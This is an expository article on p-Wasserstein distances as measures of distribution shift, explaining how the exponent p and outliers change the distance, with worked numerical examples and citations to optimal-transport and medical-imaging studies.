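# Measuring distribution shift with p-Wasserstein distances: the choice of p and sensitivity to outliers

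## What is a p-Wasserstein distance, and why measure distribution shift with it?

A p-Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each distribution is a heap of sand with total weight one, the distance is the least effort needed to reshape one heap into the other. Effort depends on how much sand moves and how far, and the exponent p, which is at least 1, sets how heavily long moves count. Gaspard Monge posed the problem of moving earth with the least effort in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich first defined the distance in 1939, in work on production planning. The distance is usually named after the mathematician Leonid Vaseršteĭn, and computer scientists also call the case p = 1 the earth mover's distance.

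Machine-learning researchers use p-Wasserstein distances to measure distribution shift, the difference between the distribution that supplied a model's training or test data (the source, μ) and the distribution of the data it is later used on (the target, ν). For example, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, trained neural networks to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in ultrasound images. They scored the outlines by Dice, which is 1 when the predicted and reference regions coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. A network trained on the CAMUS collection scored 0.935 on held-out CAMUS images but 0.514 on images from another collection, EchoNet-Dynamic. The score fell this much even though the researchers had cropped every image to the scanner's fan-shaped field of view and resized it, a step that raised the score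 for a different transfer from 0.296 to 0.777. A hospital about to install such a network would like to know how far its own images lie from the training set before any expert has outlined them.

### Couplings, W_p and W∞

A coupling, or transport plan, describes how mass moves from the source distribution μ to the target distribution ν. It is a joint distribution π on pairs (x, x′) in which x follows μ and x′ follows ν, and π(x, x′) represents the mass moved from x to x′. Because the two marginals (the distributions of x and x′ taken alone) are fixed, the plan moves all of the source mass and reproduces the target exactly. Mass at one point may be split among several destinations. Defining a Wasserstein distance also requires a ground distance d(x, x′) between single data points, such as the straight-line distance between two vectors.

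Now take a coupling, raise the distance that each bit of mass travels to the power p, average over all the mass, and take the p-th root. W_p is the smallest value that any coupling achieves:

W_p(μ, ν) = ( inf_π ∫ d(x, x′)^p dπ(x, x′) )^(1/p)

Here π ranges over all couplings of μ and ν, and "inf" (infimum) means the lowest value the expression reaches or approaches across them. W_1 is the average distance moved, and W_2 is the root mean square distance. W_p is finite if the p-th power of the distance to some fixed point has a finite average under both distributions.

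W∞ depends only on the longest move. For each coupling, find the greatest distance that any mass travels, then pick the coupling that makes this distance as short as possible. For data on finitely many points, that is the whole definition, and *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) states it in this form. With continuous distributions, pairs that carry no mass in total should not count, so the general definition uses the essential supremum, the smallest bound that holds for all but a zero share of the mass:

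W∞(μ, ν) = inf_π ess sup d(x, x′), with (x, x′) drawn from π

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives an equivalent definition of W∞ that doesn't use couplings. W∞ is the infimum of the distances δ such that, for every region A, ν puts at least as much mass within δ of A as μ puts in A. On a bounded space, W_p never decreases as p grows, and it converges to W∞ as p goes to infinity.

Each of these is a proper distance, meaning that it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality holds because a plan from μ to an intermediate distribution and a plan from there to ν combine into a plan from μ to ν. Symmetry is a limitation in practice, because a model can transfer better in one direction than the other while W_p is the same for both. The network trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.789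 on CAMUS, far better than the 0.514 in the opposite direction.

### Sorting samples on a line

In practice, we have only samples from μ and ν. The empirical distribution of n sampled points puts mass 1/n on each point. For two samples of equal size, at least one optimal coupling is a one-to-one matching, so we can compute the distance by finding which of the n! matchings minimizes the sum of the pth powers of the distances between matched points. This generally requires an assignment algorithm, but for points on a line, it is enough to sort both samples and pair points of the same rank.

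Suppose the source sample is {0, 1, 2, 3} and the target sample is {0, 1, 2, 7}. Matching the points in sorted order pairs 0, 1 and 2 with themselves and 3 with 7, so the four points move distances of 0, 0, 0 and 4.

- W1 is the average move, (0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.
- W2 is the root mean square, √(16/4) = 2.
- W∞ is the longest move, 4.

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) uses an exchange argument to prove that sorting gives the best matching for convex costs. Suppose a matching crosses, so that the smaller of two source points goes to the larger of two targets and the larger source point goes to the smaller target. Swapping the two targets never raises the total cost when the cost is a convex function of the displacement, and |x − x′|^p is convex for every p ≥ 1. Repeating these swaps until no crossings remain produces the sorted matching. In the example, sending 2 to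 7 and 3 to 2 would change the moves from 0 and 4 to 5 and 1. The average would rise from 1 to 1.5, the root mean square from 2 to about 2.55, and the longest move from 4 to 5. Since the sorted matching is best for every finite p, it is also best in the limit, so sorting gives W∞ too.

When p is above 1 and the points are distinct, the sorted matching is the only optimal one. When p = 1, other matchings can tie with it. Peyré illustrates this with books on a shelf. To turn {1, 2} into {2, 3}, one can move both books one place, or leave the book at 2 and move the other from 1 to 3. The average move is 1 either way, so both plans are optimal for W1. The mean squared move is 1 for the first plan and 2 for the second, so only the first is optimal for W2.

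### Why Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation fall short

Two older measures of difference are more familiar to most statisticians. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under μ, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

KL(μ‖ν) = ∫ log( μ(x)/ν(x) ) μ(x) dx

with a sum in place of the integral for discrete data. Total variation (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that μ and ν assign to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals the share of mass that differs between the two. (Peyré's total variation norm is twice this quantity, so it peaks at 2.)

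In the four-point example, μ puts a quarter of its mass on 3, where ν has none, so the ratio there divides by zero and KL is infinite. TV is 1/4. If we replace the 7 in the target with 3.01, KL is still infinite and TV is still 1/4, but W1 drops from 1 to 0.0025.

When the two distributions share no points, TV also reaches its maximum. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, show this with uniform distributions on two parallel vertical line segments in the plane, a horizontal distance |θ| apart. For every nonzero θ, KL is infinite and TV is 1, while W1 equals |θ| and shrinks smoothly to zero as the segments come together. They wanted to train image generators, and a measure that stays constant until the distributions overlap exactly doesn't show how to improve the generator. The same flatness makes KL and TV poor measures of shift, since they can give the same value to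 slightly darker photographs and to a wholly different kind of photograph.

TV behaves this way because it is itself a transport cost, under a ground distance that is 0 between identical points and 1 between any two different points. Every move has length 1, so the transport cost depends only on how much mass moves.

Two finite samples of continuous data hardly ever overlap, because two sets of photographs, for example, will hardly ever share an identical image. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) go further in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* and say that out-of-distribution shifts have non-overlapping support by definition. That is too strong, since three quarters of the mass in the four-point example overlaps. TV is at its maximum even between a sample of continuous data and the distribution it came from. In Peyré's example, which compares a regular grid of n points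 on the unit interval with the uniform distribution, TV is at its maximum for every n, while W1 is 1/(2n).

Binning the data can force an overlap, but the KL value then depends on the bins. Elyasi and colleagues used 64 equal-width bins for each image feature to compute KL, and computed W1 directly from the feature values. KL still has the advantage that it depends on the direction of comparison, so it could in principle reflect the asymmetric transfers between CAMUS and EchoNet-Dynamic.

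Overlap also matters when guarding against shifts that have not happened yet. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey methods that choose the decision that minimises the worst-case expected loss over a neighbourhood of the empirical distribution μ. If the neighbourhood consists of every ν with a small KL(ν‖μ), each ν puts all its mass on points already in the sample. A Wasserstein neighbourhood also contains distributions on new points close to the old ones, which is the kind of shift most people worry about.

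W1 also equals the largest gap between the average of a function f under μ and its average under ν, over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its value can change per unit of distance in its input, so these functions satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for all pairs. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives an example with all of one distribution at 0 and all of the other at 10. The values of any such function at these two points differ by at most 10, and f(x) = −x reaches that limit, so W1 is 10, which is also the distance the mass has to move.

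### The choice of ground distance

W_p has the same units as the ground distance d and cannot detect differences that d does not measure. Multiplying every ground distance by ten also multiplies W_p by ten, so a value of 3 cannot be interpreted without knowing what d measures. For images, d can, for example, compare pixels, hand-designed features such as texture, or embeddings, the vectors that a trained network computes from an image.

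Pixel distance is often a poor measure of what people regard as a large change. A visible colour cast, for example, changes every pixel of a photograph but not its content. Kumar and colleagues therefore define a distance for colour shifts as the size of the smallest adjustment to the red, green and blue channels that turns one image into the other, or infinity if no adjustment does. They define similar distances for hue and for brightness and saturation. Under such a distance, a bound on W1 limits the average adjustment over the whole dataset but lets individual images change more, which suits lighting and weather that vary from picture to picture.

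Researchers often compare large datasets through embeddings. *SOTAlign* (2026), which aligns a vision model with a language model, compares image datasets using embeddings from the vision model DINOv3 and text datasets using embeddings from the language model NV-Embed-v2. It measures distance with a sliced W2, which projects the data in many directions (500 here) and averages over the resulting one-dimensional problems. This distance correlated strongly with the aligned system's performance and could be computed without training that system.

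In the ultrasound study, the correlation between W1 and Dice depended on the features used. Elyasi and colleagues computed W1 separately for each feature, averaged the results, and correlated that average with Dice over 15 pairs of datasets. The correlation was −0.94 with features from inside the segmentation network and −0.83 with features from a network trained only to reconstruct images. For hand-designed features of the whole image, after rescaling of brightness and contrast, a measure that compares means, variances and higher moments had a stronger correlation than W1, at −0.85. These correlations are strong, but the 15 pairs come from only six datasets, and leaving out CAMUS substantially weakened several of them, including those for both kinds of network features. Averaging over single features also ignores the relationships between features. If two features always have the same sign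 in the source and opposite signs in the target, the distribution of each feature can still be the same in both, which makes the average W1 zero.

W_p measures the least movement that could explain the difference between two distributions, which may be less than the movement that took place. If points spaced evenly around a circle rotate until each lands on its neighbour's place, every point has moved but W_p is zero. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, want the coupling itself to describe the shift, and they object that using straight-line distance allows shortcuts no real process would take. Bird migration, one of their cases, follows corridors. They collect some observed pairs of before and after points, find the directions in which those points moved, and count movement in those directions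 as shorter. On synthetic and real data, this recovered the true movements better than plain W2 did. The method requires observed pairs, which a team facing a new hospital's images doesn't have.

### What to do about labels

A labelled example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, so someone has to decide what it costs to change the label. Kumar and colleagues make it infinitely expensive:

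d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = d(x, x′) if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise

Mass can then move only within its class, and W_p is finite only if every class has the same share in the source and the target. When the shares match, each class can be computed separately. W_p^p is the average of the per-class values of W_p^p, weighted by class share, and W∞ is the largest per-class W∞.

Another option is to compute a separate distance for each class, such as one between the source cats and the target cats and another between the source dogs and the target dogs, and report the largest or the average. The result then doesn't depend on class shares. A third option is to take W_p on inputs and labels jointly, with a finite penalty for differing labels, for example by adding a constant κ to d(x, x′) whenever the labels differ.

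These options can give completely different distances. Suppose a photo collection goes from half cats and half dogs to 60% cats and 40% dogs, while the distribution of pictures within each class stays the same. The distance is infinite if the label cost is infinite, and zero if it is measured separately within each class. With a finite label cost κ, the joint W1 is finite and at least 0.1κ, because a tenth of the mass has to change class.

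Recent theory uses the joint version. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is about models that adjust themselves after deployment. It uses W1 on inputs and labels jointly to approximate a drifting data stream by a series of stretches in which the distribution stays constant. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) is about prediction sets that should contain the true answer with a chosen probability. Its bound on how far the actual probability can fall below the chosen one uses the joint distance because the distances between label distributions at each input are harder to work with.

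All three treatments need labels from the target, which are usually unavailable for a newly deployed model. Without them, the distance can only be measured on inputs, so it is zero when only the labels change. Elyasi and colleagues list annotation conventions among the possible causes of shift between their datasets. If two hospitals traced the ventricle differently on identical images, the Dice score would fall but the distance between the images would be zero.

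## What changes as the exponent p grows?

In the four-point example, W1, W2 and W∞ were 1, 2 and 4. The distance never decreases as p grows, because a higher exponent gives long moves more weight. How much the distances can differ depends on whether the data space is bounded and, for W∞, on the shape of the distributions.

### W_p never falls as p rises

Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Take two exponents with 1 ≤ p ≤ q. The function r ↦ r^(q/p) is convex, so for any coupling π,

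( ∫ d(x, x′)^p dπ )^(q/p) ≤ ∫ d(x, x′)^q dπ

For p ≤ q and any coupling π, the p-th-power mean of the distance moved under π is at most the q-th-power mean. W_p is the smallest p-th-power mean over all couplings, so it is at most the q-th-power mean under every π. The smallest of these q-th-power means is W_q, so W_p ≤ W_q. Replacing the q-th-power mean with the longest move gives W_p ≤ W∞ in the same way.

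W_p is the same for every p when all the mass has to move equally far. If the target is the source shifted by a vector of length t, the shift is a coupling that moves all the mass a distance t, so W_p is at most t. Peyré proves that W_p is also at least the distance between the two means, which here is t, so W_p equals t for every p.

On a line, W2² − W1² is the variance of the distance moved, because the sorted coupling is optimal for both W1 and W2. In the four-point example, the variance is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.7. In higher dimensions, the optimal couplings for W1 and W2 can differ, and W2² − W1² is then only an upper bound on the variance under the W2-optimal coupling.

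### A partial converse on bounded spaces

Suppose no two points of the data space are more than D apart. Then d^p ≤ D^(p−1) · d for every move, since each of the p − 1 extra factors is at most D. Averaging over a W1-optimal coupling gives W_p^p ≤ D^(p−1) · W1, or

W_p ≤ D^(1−1/p) · W1^(1/p)

This bound weakens quickly as p grows. With D = 1 and W1 = 0.01, it limits W2 to 0.1, W4 to about 0.32 and W10 to about 0.63. It is the best possible bound in terms of D and W1 alone, because the two sides are equal when 1% of the mass has to move the full distance D and the rest stays in place.

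The diameter can be very large for real data. Colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with each channel scaled from 0 to 1, lie in a space of diameter about 388 under straight-line distance. If W1 is 1, the bound then guarantees only that W2 is at most about 20. On an unbounded space, W1 places no limit on W2.

As p goes to infinity, the right side tends to D whenever W1 is positive, so the bound reduces to W∞ ≤ D, which we already knew. Without further conditions on the distributions, no bound can guarantee that W∞ is small when W1 is small. Slijepčević (2008), in *Stability of invariant measures*, gives a counterexample that compares a distribution with mass 1/n at a point x and the rest at a point y to one with all its mass at y. W1 is d(x, y)/n, which tends to 0 as n grows, but W∞ is d(x, y) for every n.

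### Convergence in W_p and in W∞

A sequence of distributions converges weakly to μ if the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under μ. Weak convergence allows a shrinking share of the mass to run off to infinity, and for finite p, W_p rules this out to a degree that depends on p. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, list the rule among the basic properties of W_p: it tends to zero exactly when the sequence converges weakly and the p-th moments converge too. (The p-th moment is the average p-th power of the distance to a fixed point.)

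For example, the distribution with mass 1/n² at n and the rest at 0 converges weakly to a point mass at 0 as n grows. The distance between the two satisfies W_p^p = n^p/n² = n^(p−2), so W1 = 1/n tends to zero, W2 stays at 1, and W3 grows without limit. This can't happen on a bounded space because, by the partial converse, W_p tends to zero whenever W1 does. The same sequences then converge for every finite p, though the distance between a given pair can still vary widely with p.

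Convergence in W∞ is stricter than convergence in W_p for finite p, even on a bounded space. Slijepčević compares W∞ with total variation for distributions on a fixed number of points. If the limit has distinct points with positive weights, total variation tends to zero only if the points eventually stop moving, and W∞ tends to zero only if the weights eventually stop changing. For finite p, W_p can tend to zero while both the points and the weights keep changing, as long as the changes shrink to zero.

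It isn't enough for the supports to match (the support is the smallest closed set that holds all the mass). Two distributions on the same two points, with weights of 50% and 50% in one and 51% and 49% in the other, are a full d(x, y) apart in W∞, because one percent of the mass has to cross. Jylhä and Rajala (2015), in *L^∞ estimates in optimal mass transportation*, work out exactly what is missing. For distributions with compact support (closed and bounded, in ordinary Euclidean space), W∞ tends to zero exactly when three things happen:

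- W_p tends to zero for some finite p.
- The supports converge, so that every point of each support has a point of the other nearby.
- Any part of the distribution that stays separated from the rest by a gap eventually has exactly its limiting mass.

The last condition matters a great deal for distribution shift. Suppose cats and dogs form separate clusters in an embedding. If the share of cats rises from 50% to 50.1%, W∞ is at least the width of the gap between the clusters, while W1 rises only in proportion to the 0.1% of the mass that must cross the gap.

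### When a small W_p does limit W∞

Connected supports have no gaps of this kind, and Jylhä and Rajala prove that this is the deciding condition. A bound on W∞ in terms of W_p, valid for every ν on the support of μ, exists if and only if that support is compact and connected. In that case

W_p^p ≥ ½ · m(W∞/17) · (W∞/17)^p

where m(t) is the least mass that μ puts in a ball of radius t around any point of its support.

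The proof replaces each long move of mass with a chain of short ones. Suppose a coupling moves less than half of m(r) a distance of r or more. Divide the support into cells a few r wide, each holding at least m(r) of mass. Because the support is connected, a chain of neighbouring cells joins any two of them. The first cell sends mass to its neighbour, which sends the same amount of its own mass to the next cell, and so on. No mass now moves farther than 17r, so W∞ is at most 17r. If the support has a gap, short moves can't replace a long move across it.

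The uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 shows how far apart W1 and W∞ can be. If we move all the mass between 0 and r to the point 0, the longest move is r, and no other coupling can shorten it, so W∞ = r. The average move over all the mass, including the part that stays in place, is r²/2, which is W1. With r = 0.1, W∞ is 0.1 and W1 is 0.005, a ratio of 20, and the ratio grows as r shrinks.

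Higher dimensions make this worse, because a small ball holds less mass. De Pascale and Pinheiro (2026), in *Some reverse inequality in optimal mass transportation*, restate the standard version, which Bouchitté, Jimenez and Rajesh first proved for p > 1 and Jylhä and Rajala extended to p = 1. If μ has density at least a > 0 on a bounded, connected region of k-dimensional space with a reasonably regular boundary, then

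W∞^(p+k) ≤ (C/a) · W_p^p

with C depending only on p, k and the region. A sharp cusp in the region raises the exponent further. De Pascale and Pinheiro's example is a planar region that narrows to a point, where the exponent is p + 3 instead of p + 2 because a ball of radius t around the tip holds mass of order t³. To see what the dimension does, set C/a to 1 and take W1 = 0.01. The bound on W∞ is 0.1 in one dimension and about 0.95 in a hundred. For image data it is hard to see this inequality ever being useful, even if someone could verify its conditions.

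The theorem doesn't cover finite samples, which always have gaps, but an elementary bound does. When two samples of n points are matched, the longest move has weight 1/n in the average of the p-th powers of the distances, so W∞ ≤ n^(1/p) · W_p. The four-point example attains this bound for p = 1, where W∞ = 4 and n · W_1 = 4 × 1. The factor n^(1/p) grows with n, so the bound weakens as the samples get larger.

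### The dual form of W1

The earlier description of W1 as the largest gap in the average of a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. One half of the proof is that, for any such function f and any coupling π, the gap ∫ f dμ − ∫ f dν equals ∫ (f(x) − f(x′)) dπ, which is at most ∫ d(x, x′) dπ. Every such function therefore gives a lower bound on W1, and every coupling gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, the function and the coupling are both optimal. In the four-point example, f(x) = −x gives a gap of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, which equals the average distance under the sorted coupling, so that coupling is optimal for W1.

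The theorem also implies that W1 depends only on the difference μ − ν, so mass that the two distributions share cancels. This fails for p > 1. In the bookshelf example, leaving the shared book in place is not optimal for W2. Distances with p > 1 also have duals, but these use a pair of functions f and g with f(x) + g(x′) ≤ d(x, x′)^p, and the distance is no longer a difference between the averages of a single function under μ and ν.

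### Gaussians and shortest paths under W2

With straight-line ground distance, W2 separates a change of location from a change of shape. Its square is the squared distance between the means plus the squared W2 between the two distributions after centring both at zero. For Gaussians with means m and m′ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ′, both parts have a closed form:

W2² = |m − m′|² + tr( Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^(1/2) Σ′ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) )

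where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In one dimension this reduces to (m − m′)² + (σ − σ′)².

Peyré shows that the covariance term in this formula is the smallest squared W2 that any two centred distributions with those covariances can have. Applying the formula to the means and covariances of any two datasets therefore gives a lower bound on the true distance. The bound can be poor, since it is zero for any two datasets with the same means and covariances, however different they otherwise are.

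W2 also gives shortest paths between distributions. Peyré proves that if each bit of mass in an optimal coupling moves in a straight line at constant speed, the distributions along the way form a shortest path, and the W2 distance between those at times s and t is |t − s| times the total distance. For example, the path from N(0, 1) to N(4, 1) is at N(2, 1) halfway along, which has a single hump.

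Under W1, fading one distribution out while fading the other in is also a shortest path, although its halfway point here has two humps and nothing has moved. This path is longer than necessary under W2. For example, if all the mass starts at 0 and ends at 1, the blend with a quarter of its mass at 1 is at a W2 distance of 0.5 from the start and about 0.87 from the end. These distances add up to about 1.37, but the start and end are only 1 apart.

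### W∞ as a bottleneck matching

For two samples of n points, W∞ is the smallest distance r at which the source points can be matched one-to-one with target points no more than r away. An algorithm can test a given r by linking each source point to every target point within r and checking whether the links contain a one-to-one matching of all the points. W∞ must be one of the n² source-to-target distances, so a binary search over those distances finds it. In the four-point example, every r below 4 fails because no source point is within r of the target point 7.

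If W∞ is 0.1, we can pair off the two samples so that every point is within 0.1 of its counterpart. A finite-order distance of 0.1 doesn't guarantee such a pairing. Under W1, for example, some points may have to be matched with counterparts much farther away.

The drawback of W∞ is that it depends only on the longest move. Once 3 has gone to 7, we can permute 0, 1 and 2 without changing the longest move, so an optimal coupling for W∞ may be a poor one for most of the data. Jylhä and Rajala attribute this to a lack of convexity, and note that limits of W_p-optimal couplings as p goes to infinity remain optimal on every part of the mass. Duality is also harder for W∞. *A study of the dual problem of the one-dimensional L-infinity optimal transport* (2017) recounts that early work had to prove the existence of optimal maps without a satisfying dual.

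### A Gaussian stretched by 5%

Let the source be N(0, 1) and the target N(0, σ²) with σ = 1.05. This could be a sensor whose gain has drifted by 5%. The sorted coupling sends x to 1.05x, so a point at x moves 0.05|x|, and

W_p = 0.05 · ( E|Z|^p )^(1/p)

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable and E denotes the average. The table compares this with a target that has the same spread but a mean of 0.05.

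| Order | Spread up 5% | Mean up 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| W2 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| W4 | 0.066 | 0.05 |
| W10 | 0.099 | 0.05 |
| W100 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| W∞ | infinite | 0.05 |

W2 is the same for both shifts. The stretch is the smaller shift under W1 and the larger one under Wp for every p > 2.

W∞ is infinite because every coupling moves some mass farther than any given finite distance. If a coupling moved no mass farther than 1, all the target mass beyond 42 would come from source mass beyond 41. This is impossible because the target has as much mass beyond 42 as the source has beyond 40, which is more than the source has beyond 41. The same argument rules out any other limit r > 0, with 42r, 41r and 40r in place of 42, 41 and 40.

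The infinite distance here comes entirely from the tails of two ordinary Gaussians, with no added outliers. Real measurements have a limited range, which makes W∞ finite but not much more informative. If the sensor clips its readings at ±c, W∞ is c/21, which is about 0.19 for c = 4 and 0.38 for c = 8. Clipping at 4 affects fewer than two readings in 10,000, yet raising the limit from 4 to 8 doubles W∞.

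## How much can a few outliers change the distance?

W∞ was infinite for the stretched Gaussian because of the distribution's tails. Many datasets also contain a few points that lie far from the rest for other reasons, such as a failed sensor, a corrupted file or a very unusual patient. These outliers may be only one point in a thousand, and how much they add to W_p depends heavily on p.

### The ε^(1/p)·D rule

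Suppose a fraction ε of the mass moves, none of it farther than D, and the rest stays put. The average of the p-th powers of the distances is then at most ε·D^p, because the mass that stays contributes nothing. Taking the p-th root gives

W_p ≤ ε^(1/p) · D

As p grows, ε^(1/p) tends to 1, so the bound tends to D however small ε is.

The rule gives only an upper bound, since another coupling may give a smaller value than moving the outliers directly. For example, if points lie at 0, 1, 2, …, 999 and the point at 0 moves to 1,000, then ε = 0.001 and D = 1,000, so the bound is 1 for W1, about 32 for W2 and 1,000 for W∞. But moving every point one place to the right gives the same result, so W_p is 1 for every p.

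Outliers have their full effect on W_p when they are isolated. If they land at least R away from every source point, any coupling must move a fraction ε of the mass at least that far, so W_p is at least ε^(1/p)·R. When the outliers are far from the rest of the data, R and D are nearly equal, so the rule is close to exact.

### One point in a thousand

In this example, the source is 1,000 points at 0. The table compares three targets, made by moving one point to 100, moving ten points to 100, and moving every point by 0.1. All the source mass is at 0, so each target allows only one coupling and the rule is exact.

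| Order | One point moves 100 | Ten points move 100 | Every point moves 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| W2 | 3.16 | 10 | 0.1 |
| W4 | 17.8 | 31.6 | 0.1 |
| W10 | 50.1 | 63.1 | 0.1 |
| W∞ | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |

W1 is the same for the single outlier and the small uniform move, because the total movement is 100 in both cases. W2 is about 32 times as large for the outlier as for the uniform move, and W∞ is 1,000 times as large. Total variation is larger for the uniform move, at 1 compared with 0.001 for the outlier.

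Going from one outlier to ten multiplies W1 by 10 and W2 by 3.2 but leaves W∞ unchanged. At high orders, then, the first outlier causes most of the increase in distance.

The choice of p also matters most when outliers are rare. By the rule, the ratio of W2 to W1 is 1/√ε, which is 32 for one outlier in a thousand points but only 2.2 for one in five. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023) plot an example with one in five in *Inference via robust optimal transportation*. One sample comes from a Gaussian centred at (1, 1). In the other, 80% of the points come from a Gaussian centred at (−1, −1) and 20% from one centred at (−9, −9), all with the same spread. The outliers raise W1 between the underlying distributions from 2.8 to 5.1 and W2 from 2.8 to about 6.4, so W1 offers little protection at this level of contamination.

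### W1 is less sensitive, but it isn't robust

An outlier adds only ε·D to W1, but D has no upper limit. If the single outlier in the table moves from 100 to 1,000,000, W1 rises from 0.1 to 1,000. For every finite p, W_p grows without limit as the outlier moves farther away, no matter how small ε is. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2023) starts from this problem.

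Ma and colleagues measured this growth with a sensitivity curve. They drew 1,000 points from a standard normal distribution, replaced one with a value x, and computed 1,000 times the W1 distance between the original and altered samples. The curve rose without limit as |x| grew, while the curve for a capped version of the distance levelled off.

The other 999 points are common to both samples and cancel, so W1 is exactly |x − x₀|/1000, where x₀ is the replaced value, and the W1 curve is |x − x₀|. An outlier at x = 1,000 makes W1 about 1, as much as shifting the whole sample by one standard deviation. Once x is well outside the sample, W2 rises about 32 times as fast as W1, and W∞ rises 1,000 times as fast.

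This sensitivity is unavoidable in any distance that puts an upper bound on the difference between the means, as W1 does. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), a tutorial on robust methods, gives the standard example of how outliers move the mean. If a fraction ε of a standard normal distribution is replaced by mass at x, the mean moves by εx, which grows without limit as x does. The median moves by a bounded amount as long as ε is below one half.

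Statisticians also use the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced. It gives the change in a statistic per unit of contaminating mass, as that mass shrinks to zero. Suppose all the clean mass is at 0 and a fraction ε of it is replaced by contamination at x. Then W_p from the clean distribution is ε^(1/p)·|x|, and the influence is the limit of this distance divided by ε as ε goes to zero. For W1 the influence is |x|, which is finite for each x but has no upper bound. For p above 1 it is infinite for every x other than 0.

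### Measuring with W1 and fitting with W1

An outlier's contribution to W1 grows only linearly with distance, but it has no upper limit. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) argues that linear growth effectively caps the outlier's influence, which is wrong for the distance itself. In the paper's own test, W1 between the clean and contaminated samples rose steadily as contamination went from 1% to 4%.

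The argument works better when W1 is a loss for fitting a model. Moving a distant outlier farther away raises W1, but it may barely change which model has the smallest W1. For example, suppose we summarise points on a line by a single point z. The best z is the median under W1, the mean under W2, and the midpoint between the two extremes under W∞. For 999 points at 0 and one at 100, these are 0, 0.1 and 50. If the outlier moves to 1,000,000, the best z under W1 is still 0, although W1 grows by a factor of 10,000.

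Ma and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which each data point was the sum of ten log-normal values and they estimated a location parameter by minimising W1. The bias depended much more on the number of outliers than on how far away they were. In samples of 1,000, the bias was 0.010 with no outliers. With 10% outliers, it was 0.086 when the outliers' parameter was off by 1 and 0.100 when it was off by 4, which made the outliers about 20 times bigger. With 20% outliers, the corresponding biases were 0.172 and 0.195.

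This protection doesn't extend to very heavy tails. For samples of 100 points from a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, the W1 estimate of location had a bias of 1.55 even without added outliers.

The outlier can also be a whole dataset. Suppose we want one distribution to represent the data of five hospitals, one of which is unusual. A p-Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution with the smallest average W_p^p to all five. Brizzi, Friesecke and Ried (2024), in *$p$-Wasserstein barycenters*, show that for distributions on a line, each quantile of the barycenter tends to the median of the five corresponding quantiles as p tends to 1, equals their mean at p = 2, and tends to the midpoint between the smallest and largest as p goes to infinity. If four hospitals have the distribution N(0, 1) and the fifth has N(10, 1), the barycenter's centre tends to 0 as p tends to 1, is 2 at p = 2, and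 tends to 5 as p goes to infinity, because the midpoint doesn't depend on how many hospitals are at each extreme.

### Is the sensitivity a fault?

Suppose a network that outlines the heart is applied to images from a new hospital. The optimal coupling moves 99% of the mass a distance of 2 and the remaining 1% a distance of 30. W1 is then 2.28, W2 is 3.6 and W∞ is 30. If every image moved a distance of 2, all three would be 2.

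The distances are the same whether the 1% are black frames from a broken probe or patients with a rare heart defect, so the two cases can't be distinguished by changing p. If they are black frames, W1 describes the shift best and the higher orders exaggerate it. But the network may fail on patients with a rare defect, and W1 then barely reflects the most important part of the shift.

Nietert and colleagues treat the sensitivity as a fault. They model outliers as mass that an adversary adds to clean data, and want to recover the distance between the clean distributions. *Robust Processing and Learning* recommends total variation for outliers, and W_p for small errors that affect every measurement, such as those from a biased sensor. In *A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions*, Raghvendra, Shirzadian and Zhang (2024) call the sensitivity of W_p for p above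 1 attractive in a measure of dissimilarity, but point out that it also makes the distance sensitive to outliers and to chance differences between finite samples.

Outliers can badly harm training with distributionally robust optimization (DRO). *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) applied DRO to large real tasks in which the test data come from a subpopulation of the training distribution. DRO performed poorly and was very unstable, and the paper identified sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause. The paper's methods reweight the training examples and do not use W_p, so this is evidence about outlier sensitivity in general, not about any particular order p.

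Sensitivity to outliers is most useful when rare events are the whole concern. *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) uses W1 because it captures deviations in the tail. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) compares decisions that guard against distributions close to the data in W1 with decisions that guard against distributions close to it in W2. It concludes that the order p is "not merely a technical detail", because two such decisions can have similar expected costs but very different exposure to rare, high-impact outcomes.

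We cannot tell from the data alone whether a distant group of points is an error. Nietert and colleagues use a two-point example to show how inaccurate an estimate of the distance can be as a result. Suppose a fraction 1 − ε of the data is at x and the rest is at y. The points at y may be a genuine rare group or errors in data that should all be at x. The observations are identical, but the true distance from a point mass at x is ε^(1/p)·d(x, y) in the first case and zero in the second. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by at least half of ε^(1/p)·d(x, y) in one of the two cases.

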